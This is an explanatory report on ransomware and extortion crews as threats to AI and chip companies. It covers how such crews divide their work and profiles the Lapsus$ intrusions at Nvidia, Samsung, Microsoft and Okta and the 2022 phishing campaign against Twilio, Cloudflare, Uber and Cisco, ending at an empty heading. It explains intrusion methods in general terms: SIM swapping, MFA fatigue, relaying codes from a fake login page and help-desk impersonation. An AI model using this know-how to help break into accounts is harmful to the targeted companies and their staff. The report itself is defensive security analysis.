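# Extortion Crews and Ransomware Groups as Threats to AI and Chip Companies

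## How extortion groups work, and what AI and chip companies have that they want

An extortion crew is a criminal group that steals data, or access to a victim's systems, and demands payment not to leak, sell or destroy it. Many crews also use ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's review of online crime, counts more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. Victims have included hospitals, schools and local councils, as well as Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft and the login company Okta. In 2026 the crews reached AI companies and their suppliers. These firms hold things that hospitals don't, above all the weights of AI models, which are the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

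### From break-in to payment

Most crews collect access in bulk from whatever systems they find open, then look through it for victims that seem able to pay, rather than choosing a company first, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a September 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency. Few victims pay, so a campaign against one chosen target is rarely worth the effort. Crews usually get in through a device missing a security update, a reused password, or an email with a malicious attachment. They also use infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, login cookies and keys from an infected computer.

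Many break-ins start with a working login, and a password stops protecting an account as soon as someone else learns it. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) therefore asks for a second proof of identity. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with LAPSUS$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), written by a US panel of officials and industry experts, ranks codes sent by text message or phone call as the weakest kind. An attacker can get a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card (SIM swapping) and then receive the codes. App prompts are stronger, but an employee may approve one just to stop a stream of them (MFA fatigue), and a fake login page can capture a typed code and relay it. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a FIDO2 hardware key, is the strongest because its proof works only on the genuine site. With single sign-on, an employee logs in once to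 a central identity service, such as Okta's, and that login opens email, chat, code and much else. Anyone who captures the login, or persuades the help desk to reset it, may get the same access.

Attackers often first log in as a junior employee or contractor, then look for accounts with more access. The groups that the Cyber Safety Review Board studied found administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet, cloud access keys in Slack messages, and directions to the source code in a company's internal documentation. They mostly used well-known tools built by others. Once they had wider access, they copied whatever looked useful for extortion or sale, sometimes so hastily that they missed more valuable data.

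After copying a victim's data, crews may also encrypt its systems, depending on what would hurt the victim. According to the NCSC and National Crime Agency, some crews encrypt the systems of manufacturers and logistics companies, which cannot work without them, but threaten law firms and healthcare providers with a leak without encrypting anything. Europol sees extortion groups in general moving towards leak threats, because businesses have become better at recovering from the loss of data than from its publication. By the same reasoning, a chip factory has most to fear from a halt in production, and a chip designer or AI developer from a leak.

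The crew then demands a ransom, usually with a short deadline and a private chat page for haggling. It may add pressure by flooding the victim's website with traffic or phoning its staff. In August 2025 the ransomware group DragonForce began offering attackers an analysis of the data they had stolen, with call scripts and draft letters to use on the victim. Europol says the group markets this mainly to those who attack high-revenue organisations. If the victim refuses to pay, the crew may try to sell the files or publish them on a leak site, where a group also names its victims. Ransoms are paid in cryptocurrency, which the criminals split up and pass through several exchanges before turning it into spendable money.

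A victim can test whether a decryption key works, but it can't verify that a crew has deleted stolen data, since the crew may have kept a copy. Even if the data never reach a leak site, UK regulators can still fine the company for failing to protect personal data, as the NCSC and National Crime Agency point out.

### Brokers, affiliates and developers

Different people often carry out different stages of an attack. Initial access brokers break into networks or collect working logins, then sell the access. In ransomware-as-a-service, developers supply the ransomware and the leak site, and attackers called affiliates use them in return for a share of the ransom.

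American prosecutors have convicted people in each of these roles. Aleksei Volkov, a 26-year-old from St Petersburg, was a broker. He found weaknesses in corporate networks, sold the access to ransomware groups and took a share whenever a victim paid, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*, from March 2026. ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks* puts his fee at up to $1,000 plus a percentage. Maksim Silnikau, who was sentenced to 16 years in August 2026, worked on the developers' side. He recruited accomplices on underground forums and gave them stolen logins, according to The Record's *Belarusian cybercriminal behind Ransom Cartel gets 16-year prison sentence*. Silnikau's group used a hidden control panel to run attacks, negotiate with victims and share out the proceeds, according to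 court records summarised by Bitdefender, a security company.

In 2023 three American affiliates of the BlackCat ransomware group, Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino, agreed to give its administrators 20% of whatever they collected. One victim paid about $1.2 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. That left the three with about $960,000, or about $320,000 each. All three worked in cybersecurity. Martino's job was negotiating with ransomware groups on behalf of victims. According to the department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, BlackCat attackers also paid him to tell them how much his clients were prepared to pay.

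The affiliates' share of ransoms has grown. The NCSC and National Crime Agency wrote in 2023 that developers used to keep roughly 45% of a ransom, and that competition between services had already reduced that figure. Qilin, a dominant ransomware service in 2025, leaves its affiliates 80% to 85%, according to Europol. The ability to get into a valuable network is evidently worth more than the software.

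Some groups do all the work themselves. Conti, a large Russian-speaking operation that broke up in 2022, paid most of its attackers a salary plus commission. Cl0p works as a closed group. A crew that only steals data needs no ransomware developer. But where the work is divided, it may be hard to tell who broke in from the brand on a leak site. LockBit, then one of the biggest ransomware services, at first denied responsibility for an attack on Britain's Royal Mail. It changed its account after working out which of its affiliates had done it.

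An attack can move quickly even when different groups carry out each stage. The time between a broker's break-in and the hand-off to a ransomware crew fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to figures from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, as reported by Endigest, a service that condenses technical articles with AI. A defender who notices the broker may have no time to respond before the ransomware crew arrives.

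### Between the lone opportunist and the intelligence service

The research institute RAND has graded attackers on a scale that runs from opportunistic, financially driven criminals to well-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. At the low end, a person with little skill can buy or download existing ransomware and try it on small businesses. The source code of one strain, Dharma, was offered for as little as $2,000. At the high end, intelligence services employ salaried specialists and don't need to make a profit.

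Extortion crews span a wide middle range of attacker capability. Some have enough money to buy expensive tools, including zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. According to the NCSC and National Crime Agency, a cryptocurrency wallet linked to the head of Conti held about $95 million when that person left the group, while the remaining members could no longer pay wages. Cl0p has used several zero-day exploits, but most crews do without them because so many companies run unpatched systems that cheaper methods keep working. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard of no zero-day exploits in the attacks it reviewed, even though those attacks succeeded against some of the best-defended companies in the world.

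Criminals differ from spies more clearly in patience than in skill. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's investigations during 2025, reports that criminal groups sought immediate impact while espionage groups tried to stay hidden. The median intruder went undetected for 14 days. Endigest gives an average of 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who took remote IT jobs under false identities. A theft that needs months of quiet preparation inside a network therefore suits a state better than a crew that wants to be paid quickly.

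Their aims also differ, though less clearly. Most crews want money. Lapsus$, a loose group with several teenage members that was active in 2021 and 2022, also seems to have wanted fame and amusement, and its attacks on Brazilian health authorities may have had a political motive. A crew that wants attention has a reason to pick a famous company, so the finding that most attacks are opportunistic is less reassuring for a well-known AI developer. Europol reports that states use criminal networks as proxies for data theft and disruption, and that some of these criminals do not know whom they are serving, while others act under coercion or in exchange for protection from prosecution. The British agencies judged in 2023 that the Russian state mostly did no more than tolerate the major ransomware groups.

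### What AI and chip companies hold

| Asset | Use to a thief | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, the readable text of a company's programs | Reveals weaknesses and sometimes passwords; the owner wants it kept private | Other attackers, competitors |
| Chip designs | Save a competitor years of engineering | Competing chipmakers, states that cannot buy the best chips |
| Code-signing certificates, which show that a program comes from a named company | Make malware look legitimate | Malware writers |
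| Customer and employee data | Support fraud and further phishing; bring privacy law to bear on the victim | Fraudsters, other crews |
| Login secrets: passwords, keys and OAuth tokens, the stored credentials that let one online application act in another | Open the company's systems, and sometimes its customers' | Access brokers, other crews |
| Computing time | Runs AI models or mines cryptocurrency at the victim's expense | Miners, resellers of AI access |
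| Training data | Spares a competitor the cost of collecting it; may reveal a developer's methods | Other AI developers |
| Model weights | Let the holder run the model without paying the developer or obeying its rules | Competitors, states, criminals who want a model without safeguards |

A thief can turn some of these assets into money more easily than others. Login secrets are the easiest because criminals buy and sell them in bulk on established markets. Signing certificates are useful to any malware writer. The Cyber Safety Review Board records two that were stolen from a technology company and later found on malicious files. The Board also heard of a few cases in which attackers mined cryptocurrency.

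Source code seems to sell less well. The Board's list of thefts includes 750 gigabytes of source code and related material from a single company, yet one thief who offered the code of a well-known video game set a minimum price of only $10,000. Chip designs and model weights could be worth vastly more, but only to a buyer with factories or large numbers of AI chips. That buyer would also have to deal with criminals and trust that the files were genuine. A ransom demand is the obvious first move for a crew holding something that valuable, because the owner doesn't have to wonder whether the files are genuine.

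An extortion crew can seriously harm an AI company without reaching its model weights. RAND has pointed out that a developer can keep its weights in one guarded place, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and is much harder to contain. Intruders like Lapsus$ search for passwords in shared documents and chat channels, where some of that know-how is kept.

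### How far to trust the evidence

Court records are the most trustworthy source, especially when a defendant has pleaded guilty, as Volkov and the three BlackCat affiliates did. An indictment is only an accusation. Court records also cover only the criminals police have caught, and prosecutors' announcements tend to emphasize the damage.

Official reviews are broader but still incomplete. The Cyber Safety Review Board consulted nearly 40 organisations and individuals, but it could not compel anyone to talk. Of the 12 victims it approached, six took part, four declined and two did not reply. The board could not establish whether Lapsus$ made money from extortion. The FBI had found no evidence that anyone paid a ransom, but other experts said they had seen some victims pay.

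Regulatory filings are the next most reliable source, because a company that misleads investors in one risks legal action. A rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 gave listed companies four business days to report a cyber incident after judging it material, meaning important to investors. Reports written that quickly often lack detail, and privately held companies, including many AI start-ups, do not have to file them. Ordinary company statements are less reliable because, although the company knows its own systems best, it has an interest in making the breach sound small. A statement that there is "no evidence of access" can simply mean that nobody kept the logs.

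Security vendors see many break-ins firsthand and publish the most technical detail. But they also sell protection against the threats they describe, and their figures reflect their own customers. They disagree about which group carried out which attack, and the Board found their attributions so inconsistent that it stopped trying to attribute particular attacks to Lapsus$.

Criminals' own posts are the least reliable source. Crews have reason to exaggerate what they took, although a sample of the stolen files can prove that they took something. Leak sites also omit victims who paid, so a count of the names on them understates the number of attacks.

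Leaked messages between criminals are far more useful. *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes a leaked database with negotiation chats, victim details and Bitcoin addresses. Conti's leaked chats include more than 168,000 messages on one server alone, and *Money Over Morals* (2023) gives good reasons to think they are genuine. Gaps in the logs match the times when police disrupted the group, and Bitcoin addresses in the chats fit those that researchers had already tied to Conti. Each leak covers only one group for one period. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) notes that no complete and verified record of ransom payments exists for the trade as a whole, so every total is an estimate.

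## Lapsus$ against Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft and Okta, 2021–2022

By April 2022 Lapsus$ had broken into Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft and had reached Okta through a contractor. The group had eight to ten known members, based mainly in Britain and Brazil. Most extortion crews negotiate with their victims in private, but Lapsus$ publicized its attacks. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, it had a public Telegram channel with tens of thousands of followers, where it announced break-ins and held polls on whom to attack next.

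By some accounts Lapsus$ grew out of Cyberteam, which had defaced websites and published politicians' private details in Brazil, and Recursion Team, which specialised in SIM swapping and in posing as police to get personal data out of online services. In December 2021 Lapsus$ attacked Brazil's health ministry. The attack took down the ministry's website and systems for issuing vaccination certificates, and the group reportedly deleted 50 terabytes of data. Around New Year it put a ransom note on the website of a Portuguese television company without naming a price, before turning to much larger companies.

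Microsoft (2022), which both tracked the group and was one of its victims, reports that the attackers mostly logged in through real employees' accounts. They bought passwords and login cookies on criminal forums, or collected them with an infostealer called Redline. They also advertised for insiders who would hand over a password and approve the login prompt for a fee. The Board records offers of up to $20,000 a week for phone-company access that would let the group carry out SIM swaps. Sometimes the attackers phoned a company's help desk. A caller who sounded like a native English speaker would ask for a password reset and answer security questions, such as the employee's mother's maiden name.

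If the group gained control of a victim's cloud systems, it might create its own administrator accounts, redirect the company's email to them and remove every other administrator. It often deleted systems after copying the data, then joined the calls where staff were discussing how to handle the resulting crisis. In one case a member took over a shared screen and deleted more while the staff watched.

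### Nvidia and the mining limit

Nvidia discovered the intrusion on 23 February 2022. Public accounts do not establish how the group got in. TechPowerUp relayed reports that Nvidia's email and internal developer tools had been down for days, although the company said its business was continuing uninterrupted. On 1 March Nvidia confirmed that the attacker had taken employees' login credentials and some proprietary information and had begun to leak it, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2022). Nvidia said it had found no evidence of ransomware (Fox Business, *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*), although several news reports called the intrusion a ransomware attack.

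SecurityWeek reported that Lapsus$ claimed to have more than a terabyte of Nvidia's data. Nvidia gave no figure in its statement. The group had released about 20 gigabytes when HotHardware published *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*, and the Board puts the eventual total at about 150 gigabytes. Lapsus$ may have kept the remaining data, roughly 85% of what it claimed, or may never have had it.

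Lapsus$ made unusual demands of Nvidia. The company had been selling gaming cards designed to slow down when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so as to keep them available for gamers and steer miners towards a separate range of processors. In late February Lapsus$ threatened to publish confidential hardware data unless Nvidia issued an update removing the limit. On 1 March it demanded that Nvidia make its drivers, the software through which a computer controls a graphics card, open source, and threatened to publish them itself if Nvidia refused, according to Vumetric's *Nvidia's Stolen Code-Signing Certs Used to Sign Malware* (2022).

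Neither demand would have brought the group any money directly. After both failed, Lapsus$ offered to sell a way around the mining limit for $1 million plus a share of the buyer's proceeds. It is not known whether anyone bought it. The offer conflicted with the original demand, since nobody would pay for a bypass once Nvidia had removed the limit for everyone. Either the group was improvising or its members wanted different things.

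The first 20 gigabytes included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which let other people sign a program as though Nvidia had made it. Within days, researchers found malware signed with them on VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files. Both certificates had expired, but Windows can accept signatures made with expired certificates. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows required a trusted timestamp on such signatures if the certificate was issued after 29 July 2015, but exempted older certificates. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) therefore warned that the expiry did little to reduce the danger.

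The theft of signing certificates is hard to undo. Nvidia could sign new software with new certificates, but it could not retrieve the stolen copies, and blocking all use of the old certificates risked disabling genuine Nvidia drivers. The Board also describes attackers who signed malicious drivers with certificates stolen from another, unnamed company and used those drivers to get past security software.

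### Samsung

In early March Lapsus$ published 190 gigabytes of what it described as Samsung source code. Samsung acknowledged a breach in a statement reproduced in HotHardware's *Samsung Confirms Galaxy Source Code Stolen In Data Breach*. It said the breach involved "some source code relating to the operation of Galaxy devices" but no personal information about customers or employees, and that it expected no effect on its business. Lapsus$ also claimed to have confidential code from the chip designer Qualcomm, which Samsung did not mention in the statement. As with Nvidia, it is not publicly known how Lapsus$ got in.

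It is unclear whether Lapsus$ ever demanded anything from Samsung, according to the University of Calgary's *Samsung just had a data breach of 190GB*. It may have made no demand, since Microsoft saw cases in which the group leaked data without first trying to extort the victim. If Lapsus$ gave away 190 gigabytes of Samsung's code without asking for anything, it was probably not interested only in money.

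The files reportedly included code that runs in TrustZone, a protected part of a phone's processor that handles sensitive operations. This code would be useful to anyone looking for security flaws in Galaxy phones. Samsung's assurance about personal information does not cover this risk, which could last as long as phones running the code remain in use.

### Microsoft and the interrupted theft

Later in March, Lapsus$ posted a link to about 37 gigabytes of source code from more than 250 Microsoft projects. Microsoft confirmed that the attackers had compromised one account with limited access, and said that no customer code or data was involved. Its staff were already investigating the account when Lapsus$ announced the break-in. The announcement made them act faster, and they cut the attackers off mid-operation.

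So Lapsus$ got less data because it wanted publicity and announced the theft before the download had finished. A thief who announced it afterwards, or never, could have finished the download. Microsoft's investigation might still have caught that thief, but presumably later.

Microsoft also played down the value of what it had lost, writing that it does not rely on keeping its code secret and that "viewing source code does not lead to elevation of risk". That is a sensible way to design software, but the claim about risk only holds if the code contains no passwords or keys, and programmers do leave them there. Microsoft itself describes Lapsus$ searching code repositories for exposed credentials. About a week later, the group leaked 70 gigabytes from the software firm Globant, including administrators' passwords. Microsoft did not say in its account whether the 37 gigabytes contained anything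 similar.

### Okta and its support contractor

Okta handles logins for thousands of other organisations, so an intruder there may be able to reach many of them at once. Lapsus$ targeted Okta through Sitel, an outsourcing company whose engineers answered support requests from Okta's customers.

On 20 January 2022 Okta's security team received an alert about an attempt to add a password as a new login factor to a Sitel engineer's Okta account, according to Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022). The attempt failed because the engineer did not accept the login prompt. According to Okta's published timeline (2022), staff escalated the alert to a security incident at 23:46 and suspended the account 42 minutes later. The next evening they gave Sitel technical details to help it look for the intruder. A forensic firm then worked on the case until 10 March.

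Okta began notifying customers only on 22 March, a day after it learned that the attackers had taken screenshots of its internal tools. It told them the break-in might have affected as many as 366 customers. The count included every customer whose account any Sitel support engineer had opened between 16 and 21 January, whether or not the attackers had accessed it.

Okta (2022) announced in April that the final count of affected customers was two. A forensic firm it had hired concluded that the attackers controlled one Sitel engineer's workstation for 25 minutes on 21 January. In that time they opened the two customers' accounts through a support tool called SuperUser and looked at some information in Slack and in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. They were unable to reset any passwords, change any settings or log in directly to any Okta account.

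The figure of 366 customers was based on what Sitel's engineers had opened, and the figure of two on what the intruder had opened, so the drop is less suspicious than it looks. But the smaller figure rests on a report that Okta commissioned. Okta gave the full report to the customers on its original list, and everyone else has only the summary.

The login prompt had protected the engineer's account, but it could not stop the attackers once they controlled a computer that already had access to Okta's tools. The Board considers Okta's customers the real target and describes the intrusion as a three-stage attack, from the outsourcing company to the service provider to the customers. Okta ended its relationship with Sitel, took over management of the devices that outside support staff use to reach its systems, and admitted that it had communicated poorly.

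### What the Review Board could establish

The Board's review, which drew on interviews and about 130 public sources, is the fullest official account of the group, but it has gaps. The Board approached 12 victims, chosen from organisations that had already disclosed an attack, and half did not take part. A company that had paid to keep a break-in quiet would probably not have been among the 12.

It was also hard to tell who belonged to Lapsus$, because its members worked with other criminals, such as the ransomware group Yanluowang. The Board therefore studied several overlapping groups together instead of attributing particular attacks, and many of its findings apply to this wider set.

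The Cyber Safety Review Board received no evidence that Lapsus$ had ties to a government. When the attackers used flaws in software, a patch already existed. One security company told the Board that 40% to 60% of the Lapsus$ break-ins involved exploiting Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions on a Windows network. An intruder who controls it can get into almost anything on that network. These methods did not require a large budget, which makes the attacks more worrying for other technology companies.

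A researcher told the Board about one member who had posted on forums about breaking into networks at the age of 11 or 12. Lapsus$ claimed to care only about profit, but its chats included fierce opposition to Brazil's Covid-19 policies, so a political motive seems plausible there. Fame and profit were hard to separate because a well-known victim raised the group's standing among other criminals. The Board could not tell whether the mixed motives came from the group as a whole or from members running their own campaigns.

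The FBI found no evidence of ransom payments and knew of no sales of stolen data, but it did not rule out ransoms that victims had kept secret. The FBI and the experts who had seen some victims pay could therefore both be right. The FBI told the Board that victims sometimes hire a private response firm and never report the attack, and a company that has paid for silence has an obvious reason not to report it.

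Lapsus$ published files from Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft, which suggests that none of them paid. A crew can take the money and publish anyway, but future victims would then have little reason to pay.

The group also rarely followed up on its extortion demands. When executives at one technology company ignored its emails, nothing further happened. Lapsus$ may have made more money by stealing from individuals. According to Microsoft, its early attacks involved taking over cryptocurrency accounts and emptying them, which required no buyer or negotiation.

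### The arrests and Arion Kurtaj

Police arrested two Lapsus$ members in January 2022, before the Nvidia break-in, and released them on bail, according to YugaTech's *Teen Hacker Who Leaked GTA 6 Footage Sentenced to Indefinite Hospital Arrest*. They were Arion Kurtaj, a teenager from Oxford, and a younger teenager who cannot be named for legal reasons.

On 24 March, two days after Microsoft confirmed its breach, City of London Police announced seven arrests in connection with the group. Lapsus$ then said on Telegram that it was "back from vacation" and posted a screenshot of newly stolen data. On 1 April, the police charged two teenagers.

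Kurtaj also went back to hacking. In September 2022 he was on bail over the attacks on Nvidia and the British phone company BT/EE, and was staying at a Travelodge under police protection. Police had taken his laptop. He broke into Rockstar Games, the maker of *Grand Theft Auto*, with an Amazon Fire Stick, the hotel television and a mobile phone, according to AOL's *British teenager behind GTA 6 hack receives indefinite hospital order*. This equipment was presumably enough because the attack depended on getting into accounts rather than computing power. He threatened on the company's Slack to start releasing source code unless Rockstar contacted him on Telegram within 24 hours. He then posted clips of the unreleased *Grand Theft Auto 6* online.

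Later that month City of London Police arrested a 17-year-old from Oxfordshire on suspicion of hacking, and in October Brazilian police arrested a suspected member of the group. The FBI saw no Lapsus$ activity after September 2022 and thought the arrests were the likely reason. The Board was more cautious, since members could have changed names or joined other crews. Criminals were using the Lapsus$ name again in 2026.

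Psychiatrists judged Kurtaj, who is autistic, unfit to stand trial. The jury therefore had to decide whether he had carried out the hacks, without considering criminal intent, and in August 2023 it found that he had. On 21 December 2023 Guildford Crown Court gave him an indefinite hospital order, according to City of London Police. He will stay in a secure hospital unless doctors decide he is no longer dangerous. The judge cited an assessment that he wanted to return to cybercrime as soon as he could, according to *Autistic Teen/Elite Cybercriminal Sentenced to Life in a Secure Hospital* in Communications of the ACM.

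The younger defendant, by then 17, was found guilty of two counts of fraud, two computer misuse offences and one count of blackmail, and received a youth rehabilitation order with 18 months of supervision. Engadget's *Teen GTA 6 hacker sentenced to an indefinite hospitalization* calls the two defendants the first Lapsus$ members to be convicted, but strictly only the 17-year-old was, because a finding that a defendant unfit to stand trial committed the acts is not a conviction.

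Engadget links a $4 million ransom demand to the attacks on Nvidia and BT/EE. The Board describes a text message to a phone company demanding that sum, so BT/EE was probably the target. Nothing in the public record shows Lapsus$ asking Nvidia for a cash ransom.

### What lasting harm can be shown

The known costs are modest for companies of this size. Teiss' *Teen Hacker Behind Grand Theft Auto Leak Sentenced to Indefinite Hospital Order* puts the targeted firms' losses at nearly $10 million. Rockstar alone claimed $5 million and thousands of hours of staff time. Kurtaj's lawyers replied that the leak had done no serious harm, since the game's trailer had drawn 128 million views in four days. Nvidia had revenue of about $27 billion in the financial year that ended just before the break-in, so even the full $10 million would have amounted to about three hours of its sales.

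Nvidia suffered some disruption and had to deal with the exposure of its employees' credentials. A news report that the Board cites put the number of employees whose data leaked at 71,000. The best-documented damage was to other people, from the signed malware.

The loss of trade secrets is harder to judge. No competitor is known to have used Nvidia's files, but one that did would hide it. Most of the terabyte Lapsus$ claimed to have taken never appeared in public, so outsiders cannot tell what a competitor might have received. However, chip designs lose value as new generations replace them, and Nvidia's sales have since grown many times over. The mining limit also soon stopped mattering, because Ethereum gave up mining in September 2022.

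There is even less evidence of harm from the Microsoft theft. Microsoft reported one compromised account and no loss of customer data, and nobody has publicly traced a later attack to the stolen code. The lack of a traced attack is only weak evidence that the theft was harmless, since an attacker who found a flaw by reading the code would have no reason to reveal how.

Okta lost the least data of the four companies, but the breach may have threatened its business the most, because that business depends on other companies trusting it with their logins. The intrusion lasted 25 minutes, and Okta's leaders spent the following weeks meeting thousands of customers to explain it.

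## Getting past login checks at Twilio, Cloudflare, Uber and Cisco, 2022

In 2022 attackers got into Twilio, Uber and Cisco by tricking employees or contractors into giving up a password or approving a login. At Cloudflare three employees gave up their passwords, but the attackers still couldn't log in. All four companies had professional security teams, and Cloudflare and Cisco sell security products.

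### The 0ktapus texts

From at least March 2022, a group of attackers texted employees of technology and phone companies links to fake copies of their employers' Okta login pages. The security company Group-IB, which named the campaign, counted 9,931 stolen logins and 169 fake web domains in its report *0ktapus campaign*. It could identify 136 of the organisations whose staff fell for the texts.

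The attackers did not break into all 136 organisations. Cloudflare is on the list although nobody got in, and only 5,441 of the stolen records included an MFA code. The list may also be incomplete, because about two-thirds of the records had no work email address and Group-IB could not tell where many of the victims worked.

Cloudflare (2022) worked out how the fake login page could get past one-time login codes. When an employee typed in a username and password, the page sent them straight to the attackers over Telegram. The attackers could then enter them on the company's real login page, which at many companies would text the employee a code or ask for one from an app. The fake page asked for the code too, and the attackers could use it before it expired, because the real site accepts a valid code no matter who enters it.

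It is not clear how the attackers matched phone numbers to employers. Group-IB points out that the attackers targeted phone companies first and could have taken the numbers there. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine*, which uses another name for the same attackers, suggests that they bought the numbers from commercial data services.

### Twilio and the companies that relied on it

Twilio sends texts on behalf of other companies, including login codes. In mid-July 2022 the attackers texted hundreds of its current and former employees a link to a fake login page, claiming, for example, that their passwords had expired. According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), some entered their passwords on the page, and the attackers used those passwords to reach internal tools that held customer information.

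Twilio discovered the intrusion on 4 August and last saw the attackers in its systems on 9 August, two days after announcing the breach. Its count of affected customers rose from about 125 to 163 and then to 209, out of more than 270,000. The attackers also added their own devices to the accounts of 93 people who used Authy, Twilio's app for login codes.

Twilio later concluded that the same attackers had probably been in its systems before. On 29 June an intruder had talked an employee into giving up a password over the phone, then viewed some customers' contact details. Twilio removed the intruder within 12 hours.

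The 209 customers were a tiny share of the total, but the attackers were looking for particular people. Okta used Twilio to text login codes to some of its customers' employees. The attackers searched Twilio's console for 38 phone numbers, nearly all connected with one organisation, which Okta does not name. Okta believes the attackers already had these people's passwords, used them to trigger a texted code, and read the code in the console. They also tried this on one unrelated account and succeeded.

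The messaging app Signal used Twilio to verify phone numbers. Signal's *Twilio Incident* reports that the breach exposed about 1,900 Signal users. The attackers searched for three of those users' numbers, and one of the three users told Signal that someone had re-registered their account. Whoever re-registered it could send and receive messages as that user, but could not read old ones, because Signal keeps those only on the user's own device.

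### Why Cloudflare's hardware keys held

On 20 July, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received similar texts within a minute. Some of their relatives got them too. The attackers had registered the fake domain less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to have spotted it. Three employees entered their passwords. Cloudflare's logs show that the attackers tried to log in with correct passwords but failed because they didn't have the employees' hardware keys.

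Cloudflare gives every employee a FIDO2 key and requires it for every application. When an employee registers the key with a site, the key creates a secret that never leaves it and gives the site a matching number. The site can use this number to check signatures made with the secret, but not to make them. At each login, the site sends a new random challenge. The browser passes the challenge to the key along with the address of the site the employee is really on, and the key signs a response that is valid only for that address.

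A fake page has a different address, so the key has no matching registration and can't produce a response that the real site would accept. This works even if the employee doesn't notice that the page is fake. The employee also has no code to type into the wrong page or read out to a caller.

Twilio and Cloudflare make an unusually good comparison because they received the texts at about the same time, and Cloudflare learned from the attackers' server that Twilio was also a target. But the companies differed in other ways. Cloudflare's staff began reporting the texts almost immediately, and within three minutes its security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake site. The hosting provider took the site down 37 minutes after the first texts. This quick response would have limited the damage even without hardware keys, though it might not have prevented a break-in, since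 the attackers needed only moments to relay a code.

The failed logins are better evidence than the comparison, because the keys stopped attackers who had everything else they needed. Okta reports that the same group also targeted Okta's staff several times and failed because of the company's strict login rules. However, Cloudflare and Okta both sell login security, and a company that stops an attack has more reason to write about it than one that doesn't. Twilio, which had no successful defense to publicize, gave FIDO2 keys to all its employees after the breach.

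The keys would not have stopped the attackers' next step. After collecting a password and code, the fake page tried to download AnyDesk, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Anyone who controls an employee's computer can use whatever it is already logged in to, as the intruders did at Okta's support contractor in January 2022. No Cloudflare employee got as far as the download, and Cloudflare says its security software would have blocked the installation.

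### Repeated prompts at Uber and Cisco

At Uber and Cisco, the attackers relied on MFA fatigue, sending login prompts until someone approved one. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that such prompts sometimes came late at night.

In September 2022 this worked on an Uber contractor. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), malware on the contractor's personal device had probably stolen the password, and the attacker had probably bought it from criminals. The contractor ignored or refused several prompts and then accepted one. According to HALOCK's *Uber is taken for a ride by a hacker again*, the attacker instead claimed to have texted an employee while posing as Uber's IT staff and persuaded them to reveal a password. Both accounts could be partly true, since an attacker who already had the password might still have posed as IT to get a prompt approved.

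The attacker started with a contractor's account, which should not have given access to much. Uber says only that the attacker moved through several other employees' accounts to reach more powerful ones. KPMG's *Lessons to learn from the Uber security breach* (2022) reports that the attacker found scripts on a shared network drive that contained an administrator's password. Screenshots then appeared online showing Uber's cloud accounts, its internal chat and the console its security team used to respond to attacks.

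The attacker announced the break-in on a company-wide Slack channel and changed a network setting so that some internal sites showed employees a graphic image. Uber found that the attacker had downloaded Slack messages and had viewed or downloaded some invoice data, but it saw no sign of access to customers' accounts or the systems that run its apps. It published these findings four days after disclosing the breach, while the investigation was still under way. The attacker had also reached Uber's page on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws. This could have been more serious than the access to invoice data, because attackers can use reports of unfixed flaws to break in again, but Uber said it had already fixed every flaw in the reports that the attacker could see.

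The intruder at Cisco was more methodical. The attacker got into an employee's personal Google account, which held a work password that the employee had saved in Chrome. According to Cisco Talos (2022), the company's threat research unit, callers with various accents then phoned the employee over several days, claiming to be from support organisations the employee trusted. Login prompts kept arriving during this time, and the employee eventually approved one.

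After the employee approved one login prompt by mistake, the attacker registered several new devices to receive the prompts and could then approve later logins without the employee. Cisco's security team noticed when the attacker gained administrator rights and began logging in to many systems. The attacker still reached the domain controllers, the servers that check logins across a Windows network, and copied employees' login data from them. Cisco confirmed only one other theft, a folder of files from one employee's online storage, and said the files were not sensitive.

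The attacker spent weeks trying to get back in after Cisco removed them and reset everyone's password. They guessed that some employees had changed only one character of their old password. They emailed Cisco's executives, once attaching a screenshot of a list of the stolen files, but never asked for money. Computer Weekly reported that Cisco discovered the break-in on 24 May and disclosed it on 10 August, after its name appeared on the leak site of the ransomware group Yanluowang.

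Cisco Talos believes, with "moderate to high confidence", that the intruder at Cisco was an initial access broker with ties to Yanluowang and Lapsus$. Talos saw no ransomware, but the intruder's methods resembled the usual preparations for using it, so Cisco may have interrupted an attack meant to end in encryption and a ransom demand. The attacker at Uber, by contrast, revealed the intrusion by posting on Slack.

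Number matching makes accidental approval much harder. The login page shows a number that the employee has to type into the app, so an employee who didn't start the login has no number to type. But a fake login page can display the right number, and a caller posing as support can read it out. The callers who phoned the Cisco employee for days might well have got past number matching.

### SIM swaps and bribed phone-company staff

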